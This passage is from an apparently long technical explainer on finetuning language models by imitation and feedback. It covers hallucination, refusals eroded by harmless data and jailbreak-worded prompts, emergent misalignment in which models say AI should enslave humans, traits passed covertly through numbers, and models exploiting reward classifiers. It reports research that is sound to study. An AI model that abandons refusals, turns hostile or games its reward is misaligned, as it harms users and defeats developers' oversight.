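| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got almost half of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, although it had answered them reliably before finetuning. Fifty passes over HighlyKnown facts did almost no damage, so the length of training alone does not explain the errors. In mixed datasets, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so the best version had learned few of the unknown facts. Removing the unknown facts from the data barely changed its accuracy.

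Gekhman and colleagues summarise the effect with a regression:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment with that mix, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between the best version and the last. The researchers fitted the regression to these same training runs, so the agreement does not independently confirm it.

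Training the model on facts it didn't already know also lowered its accuracy on seven kinds of question that were not in the training data. For instance, learning new facts about locations could make the model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that weren't based on what it knows.

This effect differs slightly from the one Schulman described. He worried that a model would guess when it should admit ignorance, but these models had never seen an example of admitting ignorance and so answered everything. The experiment measured damage to knowledge the model could previously use. A habit of guessing could cause that damage, but so could a simpler mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated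 contexts, so a model might give them to the wrong questions without having learned to guess. The 2024 experiment also covers only one model and short answers, so the size of the effect in an ordinary assistant is unknown.

The experiment also bears on the superficial alignment hypothesis. All the training sets used the same question format, yet training on MaybeKnown facts produced a better model than training on HighlyKnown ones. The difference came mainly from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% compared with 60.1%. Finetuning seems to have taught the model not just a format but also how to retrieve facts it knew only weakly.

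### Blind guesses

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the guessing habit more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose that when a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, it learns the one distribution of answers that does best across all of them, which they call an intelligent "blind guess". In the birthplace example, this guess would be the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The finetuned model should fall back on it when it later receives an unfamiliar question.

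Researchers finetuned two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one copy's training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D; in the other's, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the spread of answers to the unfamiliar questions in its training data. The two datasets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have determined how each model guessed.

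Models trained with reinforcement learning also guessed when a wrong answer and a refusal to answer both lost 3 points and a right answer earned 2. A random guess among four options has an expected score of −1.75, which is better than the −3 for refusing. When refusing carried no penalty, the models declined unfamiliar questions. A badly chosen reward can therefore lead to guessing, as imitation can.

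### Why InstructGPT's figures seem to disagree

The supervised version of InstructGPT made up information much less often than GPT-3, the opposite of what would be expected if cloning taught models to make things up. With model sizes combined, OpenAI reports made-up information in 41.4% of GPT-3's outputs, 7.8% of the supervised models' and 17.2% of InstructGPT's. Ouyang and colleagues give a slightly higher figure for InstructGPT, 21%. On either figure, RLHF undid part of the improvement from cloning.

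But these outputs came from "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising a text, where the prompt contains everything needed for the answer. The labeller and the model have the same information, so the demonstrations contain nothing the model has to guess. By Gao's argument, such demonstrations should do no harm. Labellers who keep to the source text even show the model how to answer without making things up.

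TruthfulQA tests Schulman's argument more closely, because the model has to answer from memory. Cloning hardly changed the share of answers that were both true and informative, while RLHF raised it sharply. The test is still indirect, since most of the questions concern popular misconceptions rather than facts missing from the pretraining text. OpenAI's figures are therefore compatible with Schulman's argument but don't confirm it.

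### Demonstrations that admit ignorance

The simplest remedies are to stop training early or to remove unknown facts from the demonstrations. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 took the second approach, keeping their examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. But if developers remove every question the model can't answer, they lose the chance to show it what to do when it doesn't know.

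Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", using a dataset in which half the facts were unknown. The finetuned model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 replies of "I don't know". The model trained on the true answers got 43 right and 57 wrong. Relabelling thus led to about 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones, which most users would probably accept. Accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes through the training data, so it no longer fell with longer training.

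When a model answers "I don't know" depends on which training questions carried that label. Kang and colleagues trained one model with "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions, and another with the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random. The first model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar, while the second gave it equally often whether or not it could have answered correctly.

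Schulman had said that cloning could teach a model how to express uncertainty, but that learning when to express it would require reinforcement learning. These results suggest that cloning can teach both if the developer first measures what the model knows. That takes a lot of sampling, and Gekhman and colleagues needed over 15 million answers to sort their dataset. The labels are also specific to one model, and a model that knew more would learn from them to withhold facts it knows. Neither experiment solves the problem for long answers, where a single paragraph may mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't.

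### Refusals lost to harmless data

Developers often finetune an assistant again to specialise it, for example in medicine or programming. They expect everything else to stay the same, including the model's refusal of harmful requests. Earlier researchers had found that refusals can weaken even when the new data is harmless. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, looked for the properties of harmless data that cause this.

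Researchers finetuned three openly available assistants on four datasets, then asked each one 5,000 harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that another model judged unsafe. For the reformatted datasets, a separate model had rewritten the training answers as clearly itemised lists.

| Finetuning data | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Singaporean culture | 4.1 | 21.7 | 4.4 |
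| Medicine | 15.3 | 41.2 | 11.1 |
| Medicine, reformatted | 4.5 | 37.7 | 6.3 |
| Python code | 4.3 | 29.8 | 3.2 |
| Python code, reformatted | 2.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 |
| Science and technology | 3.7 | 46.7 | 5.6 |
| Science and technology, reformatted | 1.5 | 12.2 | 5.3 |

The damage varied greatly. Mistral became less safe after finetuning on any dataset in its original form, while Llama-3 clearly did so only after finetuning on medicine. But plain questions do not reveal all of the damage. On another 5,000 questions, worded to get around a model's refusals, Llama-3 gave unsafe answers 36.7% of the time before finetuning and 73.4% of the time after finetuning on Python code, although its score on plain questions had not changed.

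In eight of the nine comparisons, models trained on the reformatted answers gave fewer unsafe answers to plain questions. Li and colleagues conclude that models have a preferred answer structure and retain more of their refusal behaviour when new data follows it. But the experiment doesn't isolate structure, because the model that rewrote the answers was an assistant trained to be safe and may have changed their wording and tone as well as their layout.

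Besides format, the identity the data gives the model also seems to matter. The Singaporean data, which did little harm, contains thousands of answers with phrases such as "as an AI". These phrases seem to cue the identity the model had when it learned to refuse, and Llama-3 became much less safe when trained on a version without them. Training the model to play another role can have the opposite effect. Removing role-play from the medical data reduced Llama-3's unsafe answers to the adversarial questions from 95.8% to 77.3%, but it made Qwen2 slightly less safe on plain questions.

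### Why unrelated training weakens refusals

Nothing in a medical answer tells a model to help with a crime, so it isn't obvious why training on one should weaken refusals. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical explanation. They define a model's alignment score as the probability that its answer is acceptable, averaged over prompts, and calculate how one small step of supervised finetuning changes it. In a simplified case, the change at a given point in the answer is proportional to

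$$-s\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s)\sum_i b_i^2 + \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the answer will be acceptable, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities that token $i$ comes next in acceptable and unacceptable answers, and $p_i$ is that token's probability in the new training data. The simplified formula assumes that the two kinds of answer begin with different tokens.

The first two terms, which Huang and colleagues call the "rebound force", do not depend on the new data. The last term, the "driving force", is positive if the data resembles acceptable answers and negative if it resembles unacceptable ones.

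Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, always beginning with "Sorry", and its harmful answers are spread evenly over five other openings. The rebound force is then −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.88. If none of the new training answers begin with any of these six openings, the driving force is zero and the refusal rate falls. If they all begin with "Sorry", the driving force is 1, which outweighs the rebound. This fits earlier findings, mentioned by Li and colleagues, that safety does not fall when the new data also includes refusals of harmful requests.

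The formula also predicts that varied refusals last longer. If the model spread its refusals evenly over five openings of their own, the rebound force would be only −0.16. Huang and colleagues report experiments consistent with this prediction.

The simplified formula treats a medical question and a harmful request as if the model handled them alike. The full version weights each term by how strongly training on one affects predictions for the other, and the theory assumes that these relationships stay roughly stable during training. Because the theory describes small steps, it predicts the direction of a change better than its final size.

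A more encouraging consequence of the theory is that a model that has lost its refusals should relearn them faster than it first learned them, because the earlier training still affects which tokens it associates with acceptable answers. Huang and colleagues report faster relearning in their experiments. A fall in the refusal rate therefore does not show that the effects of the earlier training have disappeared.

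### Insecure code and general hostility

A model that loses its refusals still attempts what the user asks. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a stranger effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained no hostile statements.

The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to people who had asked for something harmless. On a broader set chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. Several open models also showed the effect, usually less often. Most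 answers were still ordinary, but the training had made hostile ones possible on almost any subject.

Control experiments narrowed down the cause. A model trained on secure code showed no such change, so finetuning on code was not responsible. In the most informative control, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The effect therefore depended on what writing insecure code implied in its context, since the flaws in the code were not enough to cause it.

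A similar inference about the author could explain why Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples. Someone who gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user is probably careless or malicious, while someone who gives it to a teacher who asked for it is being helpful. Finetuning on examples with unsuspecting users may make the model more likely to write like a careless or malicious person in general. The effect on Codex lasted only as long as the prompt, but finetuning changes the model's parameters, so its effect persists across prompts.

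Researchers at OpenAI found evidence for this view in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after such training and identified features associated with misaligned characters. The feature they call "toxic persona" influenced the behaviour most. Further finetuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment. The usual doubts about sparse autoencoders apply to this evidence.

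*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that does not require a persona. The researchers added an instruction to the training prompts that asked for the unwanted trait, then tested the models without that instruction. These models showed the trait much less. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted output less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. This is consistent with the cloning loss, which corrects the model most on improbable tokens.

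The control in which the user gives a reason for wanting insecure code fits both explanations, because the reason makes the assistant look like a more helpful character and also makes the insecure code more predictable. To separate the two, researchers would need training data that was surprising but implied nothing bad about its author, or data that was unsurprising but did imply something bad. Betley and colleagues left the full explanation as an open question.

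### Traits that pass through numbers

In all the experiments so far, a careful reader could see what the demonstrations contained. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, used demonstrations where this was not possible. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not just numbers, then finetuned a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student's answer was "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before finetuning.

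Teachers passed on misalignment in the same way. When training on insecure code had made the teacher misaligned, its students gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, even though the researchers had also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect usually disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. If the numbers had contained a hidden message about owls, other models should have been able to learn it too. Cloud and colleagues explain the result with a theorem about models that start from the same parameters. The idea is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Suppose the teacher differs from the student by a small change in parameters, $\Delta$. On any given input, this changes its output by approximately $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the sensitivity of each output to each parameter. A training step that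 moves the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's parameters by $\alpha J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\alpha J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \alpha\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student's parameters in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it. If the student and teacher start from different parameters, the matrices $J$ no longer match and the result does not hold.

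The theorem applies to small steps and does not show that a particular trait will transfer. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced most of the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have produced different output. Leaving these tokens out of the loss largely prevented the transfer. Paraphrasing the prompts usually stopped it too, which suggests that the effect is fragile outside controlled experiments.

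Many developers train on another model's outputs, but the conditions for subliminal learning are often missing. DeepSeek's smaller student models, for example, started from other companies' base models. The risk is greater when a developer finetunes a model on text generated by another version of the same model, as in Self-Instruct.

### How far one explanation reaches

In each case, the developer controls only what the model writes on the training examples, and the same parameters determine everything else it writes. But the idea that a model learns whatever pattern explains its demonstrations fits some cases better than others.

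The idea of an unintended lesson fits invented facts best. When the labellers know more than the model, guessing lowers the training loss, so training rewards it. The idea fits insecure code less well, because a model could match those demonstrations perfectly by writing insecure code and staying friendly on every other subject. Hostility must therefore spread to those subjects because of what pretraining has already linked in the model. Medical data contains no pattern about harmful requests, so when a model trained on it refuses fewer of them, that looks more like a side effect than a lesson. In the subliminal experiments, training on the teacher's numbers passes on a trait only when the student has nearly the same parameters as the teacher.

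Lost refusals and emergent misalignment can also occur separately, so a test for one could easily miss the other. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code model with one that had learned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often but gave more hostile answers to ordinary questions.

Reading the demonstrations would not reliably prevent any of this. A reviewer might notice the insecure code, but would have no reason to reject a correct fact, a sound medical answer or a list of numbers. Whether a fact is unknown or a list of numbers carries a trait depends on the model being trained. Developers therefore have to test the finetuned model as well as check the data, and the tests have to include subjects that the data never mentions.

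## Imitation compared with learning from feedback

Unlike behaviour cloning, RLHF trains a model on judgements of its own answers. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its purely supervised counterpart about 73% of the time. Two theoretical arguments predict such an advantage. First, a cloned model learns by continuing text written by others but has to continue its own text when used. Second, judging an answer can be easier than writing one. Each argument holds only under certain conditions, and language models meet some of these conditions better than others.

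### How small errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that an imitator's predictions affect its later inputs. This violates a standard assumption of statistical learning, that examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

Suppose that a clone picks a bad token with probability $\epsilon$ whenever the text so far could have come from the demonstrator, and that an answer has $T$ tokens. In the worst case, the first bad token leads to text unlike any demonstration, and every later token is bad too. A first mistake at token $t$ then spoils $T-t+1$ tokens. Since the chance of a first mistake at any given token is at most $\epsilon$, the expected number of bad tokens is at most

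$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\le \epsilon T^2$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 tokens, $\epsilon T^2$ is 10, and the sum itself is about 5. If a mistake spoiled only its own token, the expected number of spoiled tokens would be $\epsilon T$, or 0.1. In the worst case, about 90% of answers contain no mistake, and the others are wrong from the first mistake to the end.

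Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, credit the quadratic bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, who found problems with only three states where the performance loss does grow quadratically. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached, and trains on the replies. If an expert can recover from any single mistake with a small, fixed loss, the total loss grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. For a language model, labellers would have to keep advising on how to continue the model's half-finished answers, which would be slow and expensive.

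Early errors in generated text do not always compound as badly as in the worst case. A wrong number early in a calculation can make every later line wrong, but a clumsy phrase at the start of an email usually does not affect the rest. A model cannot delete a token, but it can write that its last step was wrong if it has learned to do so. Reasoning traces often include checks and restarts, so cloning them may teach a model to recover from errors that a polished answer would never contain.

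### Why longer answers need not be harder to clone

The calculation above takes the error rate per token as given. Foster and colleagues ask how the cost falls as a learner receives more demonstrations, and find that the answer depends on the loss. For a learner that simply counts wrong actions, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow with the square of the length. For the log loss, which language models use, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

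$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the average total reward, $\pi^*$ the demonstrator, $\hat\pi$ the clone, $R$ the largest total reward an answer can earn, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner chooses from. The length of an answer does not appear in the bound. If a fully correct answer earns 1 and the learner chooses among a million policies, then with 14,000 demonstrations the clone's average total reward is at most 0.01 below the demonstrator's, with 95% confidence, whether answers have ten tokens or ten thousand.

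The proof compares whole answers instead of single tokens. Until the clone and a deterministic demonstrator first disagree, they have written the same text, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is writing. Minimising the log loss fits the probability of whole answers and so limits this chance directly. The earlier arithmetic remains correct for a fixed error rate of 0.001. But a longer demonstration also contains more tokens to learn from, which under the theorem's conditions offsets the extra opportunities for error.

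For language models, these conditions mean that the learner's set of policies must include the demonstrator and that the set's complexity must not grow with the length of the answer. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, which helps with the second condition. The first is doubtful when people write the demonstrations, because a labeller who looks up a fact uses information the model does not have. If even the best available policy errs at some fixed rate per token, the bound based on counting errors again grows with length. The guarantee for log loss holds only if some available policy is close to the demonstrator in a stricter sense.

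The formula also assumes that the demonstrator always responds to the same situation in the same way, which labellers do not. When responses vary, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it can require four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every token has its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

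Foster and colleagues tested the theory by cloning neural networks with networks of the same design, which ensured that the clone could represent the demonstrator. Longer episodes did not noticeably widen the gap between clone and demonstrator in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. The gap did grow with length in a simple language task that required closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the demonstrator, which had to become more complex to handle longer sequences.

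They also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, asking the demonstrator for advice during training cannot beat log-loss cloning in the worst case. This result compares two forms of imitation, so rewards may still help. In one of their constructed problems, the demonstrator behaves in a complicated way that has little effect on the outcome. A learner that acts and then finds out how good each available action was needs only a few attempts, whereas an imitator needs more demonstrations as the behaviour becomes more complicated.

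### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration identifies one acceptable output without showing how good the alternatives are. Jiang and colleagues make this precise by writing the cloning update as if it were reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs. If $y^*$ is the demonstrated output for request $x$, the implied reward for any output $y$ is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

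where the numerator is 1 for an exact copy of the demonstration and 0 for anything else, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model.

Suppose a model gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 0.001, a good paraphrase 0.3 and a false answer 0.3. The rewards implied by behaviour cloning are 1,000, 0 and 0. A person judging the three would probably score the first two equally and the third lower. Many demonstrations of similar requests can teach the model to avoid false answers, but a low score for the false answer tells the model directly that it is worse. The score also addresses an error the model actually makes, which a labeller writing demonstrations may never think of.

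Learning from feedback can only reinforce answers that the model produces. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight answers, the chance that any of them is correct and gets rewarded is only about 0.8%. A demonstration gives the model a successful answer to learn from directly. This is one reason to start with behaviour cloning, even when a reliable reward is available.

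### When judging is easier than writing

A reward model seems unnecessary in theory. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and that sampling outputs from the language model adds no new preferences. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, training a language model directly on the comparisons gives the same result as using a reward model.

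To test this, they trained models from the Pythia family to summarise online posts. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the better output in each pair. One version learned offline, from a fixed set of human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the language model, and paired the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The online version's win rate, judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about the same when they changed the amount of data.

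Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that recognising a good summary requires a simpler rule than writing one. They compare this to a maze, where checking a route only means confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one means knowing which way to turn at every junction. If simpler rules take less data to learn, a model will learn to judge summaries well before it learns to write them well, and reinforcement learning can then search for outputs that it judges to be good.

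Several results support this. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as a reward model the same size as the language model. The online advantage also almost disappeared when the researchers made judging and writing similarly hard. For two-word summaries, it was at most about one percentage point. It vanished when the score was ROUGE-L overlap with a reference summary, since a judge that has the reference could copy it. The advantage may have been small for two-word summaries because the task leaves little room for any method to improve. That explanation fits the ROUGE-L test less well, because more offline training still raised the score slightly.

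The experiments, which cover only summarisation, compare two ways of learning from preferences, so they do not measure how much feedback adds to cloning. One theoretical result does concern cloning. If a developer treats every demonstration as better than the model's own sample, a simple version of the resulting update is, on average, identical to ordinary cloning. Sampling the model's own outputs is therefore not enough, because training also has to distinguish good samples from bad ones.

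A judge can be trained from demonstrations alone, without human comparisons. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) describes how to do this by training a classifier to tell the demonstrator's outputs from the model's. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for outputs that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. In principle, this leads the model to concentrate on answers the demonstrator would probably give, whereas cloning leads it to spread probability over everything in the data. But a model can get a high reward by exploiting faults in the classifier, and Sun and van der Schaar found that they needed a specially designed reward model to prevent this.

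### Whether cloning only memorises

The best-known statement of a common view of the two methods is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Their experiments used synthetic tasks and training without long reasoning traces. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether such results show a limit of behaviour cloning or only the effects of short training, uneven data and weak base models.

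Their main dataset has 20,480 mathematics problems with reasoning traces and solutions written by Qwen3-32B, all with correct final answers. After they finetuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model for one pass through the data, it was better at mathematics but had gained little on some other reasoning tests and was worse at following instructions, as in the earlier reports. When they trained for eight passes, scores on several tests outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. The model's answers were longest when its scores were lowest, and grew shorter as the scores recovered.

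Repetition itself seems to have helped. The researchers compared eight passes over 2,500 examples with one pass over 20,000, using the same number of training steps and the same number of examples per step. The repeated small set gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, against 48.0% for the large set. Eight passes over the full set, with larger steps, gave 66.0%. Researchers who stop after one pass could therefore mistake incomplete learning for a failure to generalise. But scores fell broadly when 16 passes were combined with a high, constant learning rate.

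The choice of data made a large difference. The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter model after training on different datasets. NuminaMath contains lower-quality solutions, and Countdown is a toy arithmetic game. The last column shows a reward model's average score for answers to AlpacaEval's open-ended requests.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
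|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics with traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 1.42 |
| Same answers, traces removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 | 2.11 |
| NuminaMath | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 | −0.45 |
| Countdown with traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 1.36 |

Training on traces from Countdown, an arithmetic game, improved performance in programming and postgraduate science, although the game contains almost nothing about either. This is strong evidence against pure memorisation. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned habits such as checking a step and abandoning a failed approach. The gains depended on the strength of the base model. Weaker models trained on the same mathematics traces improved little or got worse. They tended to write at length without the reasoning that made long traces useful.

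Training made models less resistant to harmful requests, and the drop was much larger when the data included traces. Models trained on traces sometimes justified answering such requests in their reasoning, for instance on the grounds that the answer was for educational purposes.

These results show that cloning can generalise across subjects, which refutes the strongest reading of the 2025 title. They compare finetuned models with their base models, so they do not show that cloning generalises as well as reinforcement learning. Comparing the two methods would require training the same base model on the same problems with each, and giving each enough training.

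### From reasoning scores to user requests

Results on reasoning carry over only partly to following user intent. In the table above, removing the traces that improved mathematics most gave higher scores on both IFEval and AlpacaEval. Ren and colleagues found the same with the other two base models on which they compared the datasets. For one of them, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2.5, training on traces lowered the IFEval score from 51.1% to 46.9%, while training on the answers alone raised it to 52.6%. The answers came from a model that was already an assistant, so even mathematics solutions may have taught a base model how an assistant replies.

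In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on requests that a model has to turn into calls to outside software. When a user orders food in Spanish, for example, the model might choose the right function but fill in the details in English, so the order fails. They translated an English benchmark into other languages, selected 832 exchanges where this problem could arise, and trained models on the Spanish ones.

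Cloning removed much of the problem and worked about as well as reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. The reinforcement learning methods included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a request and favours those that score above the group's average. Its extra gains were small and appeared mainly on unfamiliar functions and in preserving general reasoning ability. The correct behaviour is easy to demonstrate, since the details should be in the user's language unless the software requires another. Feedback from a judge adds little when a few examples can show what the user wants this clearly.

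Feedback also suits some other kinds of intent, but it is less reliable for them. People may find it easier to judge whether an explanation is clear or a story is moving than to write a good example themselves. Judging an unfamiliar factual claim can be as hard as writing one, because the judge has to know or find the fact. The crowdworkers in the False Promise study rated confident but inaccurate answers highly, and a reward model trained on such ratings would reinforce the same confidence. Mathematics avoids this problem because a program can compare the final answer with a known one. An advantage for reinforcement learning in mathematics therefore does not show how well it works when the reward is a guess about what people want.

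### Keeping earlier abilities

Finetuning can also damage abilities the model already has. Ren and colleagues note that many comparisons of cloning and reinforcement learning measure this forgetting rather than the ability to generalise to new tasks. A method that forgets little may not generalise well, because changing a model very little will preserve its old abilities but may not teach it much.

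There is a mathematical reason to expect less forgetting from training on a model's own outputs. Let $p$ be the probability that model $\pi$ already gives an acceptable answer to a request, and let $\pi_{acc}$ be the model's distribution restricted to acceptable answers and rescaled to sum to one. For any policy $q$ that gives only acceptable answers,

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{acc})+\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

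The smallest possible change is therefore $\ln(1/p)$, which a model achieves by keeping only its acceptable answers, in their existing proportions. If a quarter of its answers are acceptable, the distance is 1.39. If a demonstrator always gives the same acceptable answer, and the model assigns that answer a probability of $10^{-20}$, the model would have to move a distance of 46 to imitate the demonstrator perfectly.

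Reinforcement learning starts by raising the probability of good answers the model already gives, so it tends to make smaller changes at first. Cloning has no such tendency. But how much the model changes on the training requests does not determine how much it changes on others, and long reinforcement learning can also take a model far from where it started. Many reinforcement learning methods, including the GRPO setup that Chauhan and colleagues used, also add a penalty for moving away from the original model. That penalty may explain some of reinforcement learning's advantage in retaining earlier abilities, and a developer could add it to cloning as well.

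### Reweighting the demonstrations

Some researchers try to get part of this benefit while still training on fixed demonstrations. Since cloning makes its largest corrections where the demonstrated token is least probable, they change the loss to weaken those corrections. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Jiang and colleagues describe, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token. If training treats the weight as a constant, the push on the demonstrated token's score changes from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$:

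| Probability of demonstrated token | Ordinary cloning | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Treating the weight as a constant is essential. If training could also change the weight, then whenever the demonstrated token had a probability below about 0.37, training could lower the loss by making that token even less likely.

*Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole demonstrations. The method compares each demonstration's average loss per token with the rest of its batch. Demonstrations with average loss or lower keep their full weight. The weight falls to 37% for a demonstration one standard deviation above the average and to 14% for one two standard deviations above. After 3,000 steps, the method can also substitute the model's own answers for a few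 of the demonstrations that persistently remain hardest for it. The researchers report better results on mathematics tests than ordinary cloning or DFT with several families of models.

If a demonstration is improbable because it states a fact the model does not know, giving it less weight may avoid some of the damage that Gekhman and colleagues observed. But if it is improbable because it corrects a mistake the model makes confidently, reweighting weakens the correction where it is most needed. The loss does not distinguish between these cases. The replacement step has a similar weakness, since the published procedure does not check whether the model's new answer is correct.

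### Correcting a model's own attempts

On-policy distillation combines the student's own text with a teacher's judgement. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how probable it finds each token the student chose. In one version, training minimises the average over the student's answers of

$$\sum_t\left[\log \pi_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log \pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher, $x$ the request and $y_t$ the token at position $t$.

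In the earlier translation example, suppose that after "Le chien" the student gives the grammatical mistake "courir" a probability of 0.45 and the teacher gives it 0.01. If the student writes "courir", that token adds ln 45, or about 3.8, to the loss. If it writes "est", which is acceptable and has a probability of 0.2 under the student and 0.3 under the teacher, the token adds −0.4. Cloning the single demonstration "court" would have lowered the probability of both words. The student also gets a signal at every token, rather than a single reward for the whole answer, and it gets that signal on text it generated itself.

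This requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a shared vocabulary, but companies that sell access to closed models often provide only text. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, therefore had the teacher edit the student's failures. Their students are small models that use a web browser. Compounding errors are a practical problem for these models because one wrong click can lead to a page that no demonstration covers.

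The student first clones successful demonstrations by the teacher, then attempts the training tasks itself. For each failure, the teacher finds the first mistake and rewrites the student's reasoning and actions from there on. When the corrections were used unchanged, most of the loss came from differences in style, because the student assigned very low probability to the teacher's wording, especially in the reasoning. The actions that fixed the mistakes accounted for only a few percent of the loss. To address this, the researchers had the teacher write in the student's style and gave more weight to reasoning that made the corrected action more likely. Their students' success rates were roughly 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than those of students trained by cloning, by reinforcement learning on final outcomes, or with other kinds of teacher edits.

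Jiang and colleagues describe several ways to combine demonstrations with rewards. In one, the model receives the first part of a correct solution and writes the rest. It learns from the given part by cloning and from its own part by reinforcement learning. This makes success more likely on problems the model could not solve alone. Another method uses demonstrations while the model performs badly and switches to rewards once it performs well.

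### Cloning as preparation for reinforcement learning

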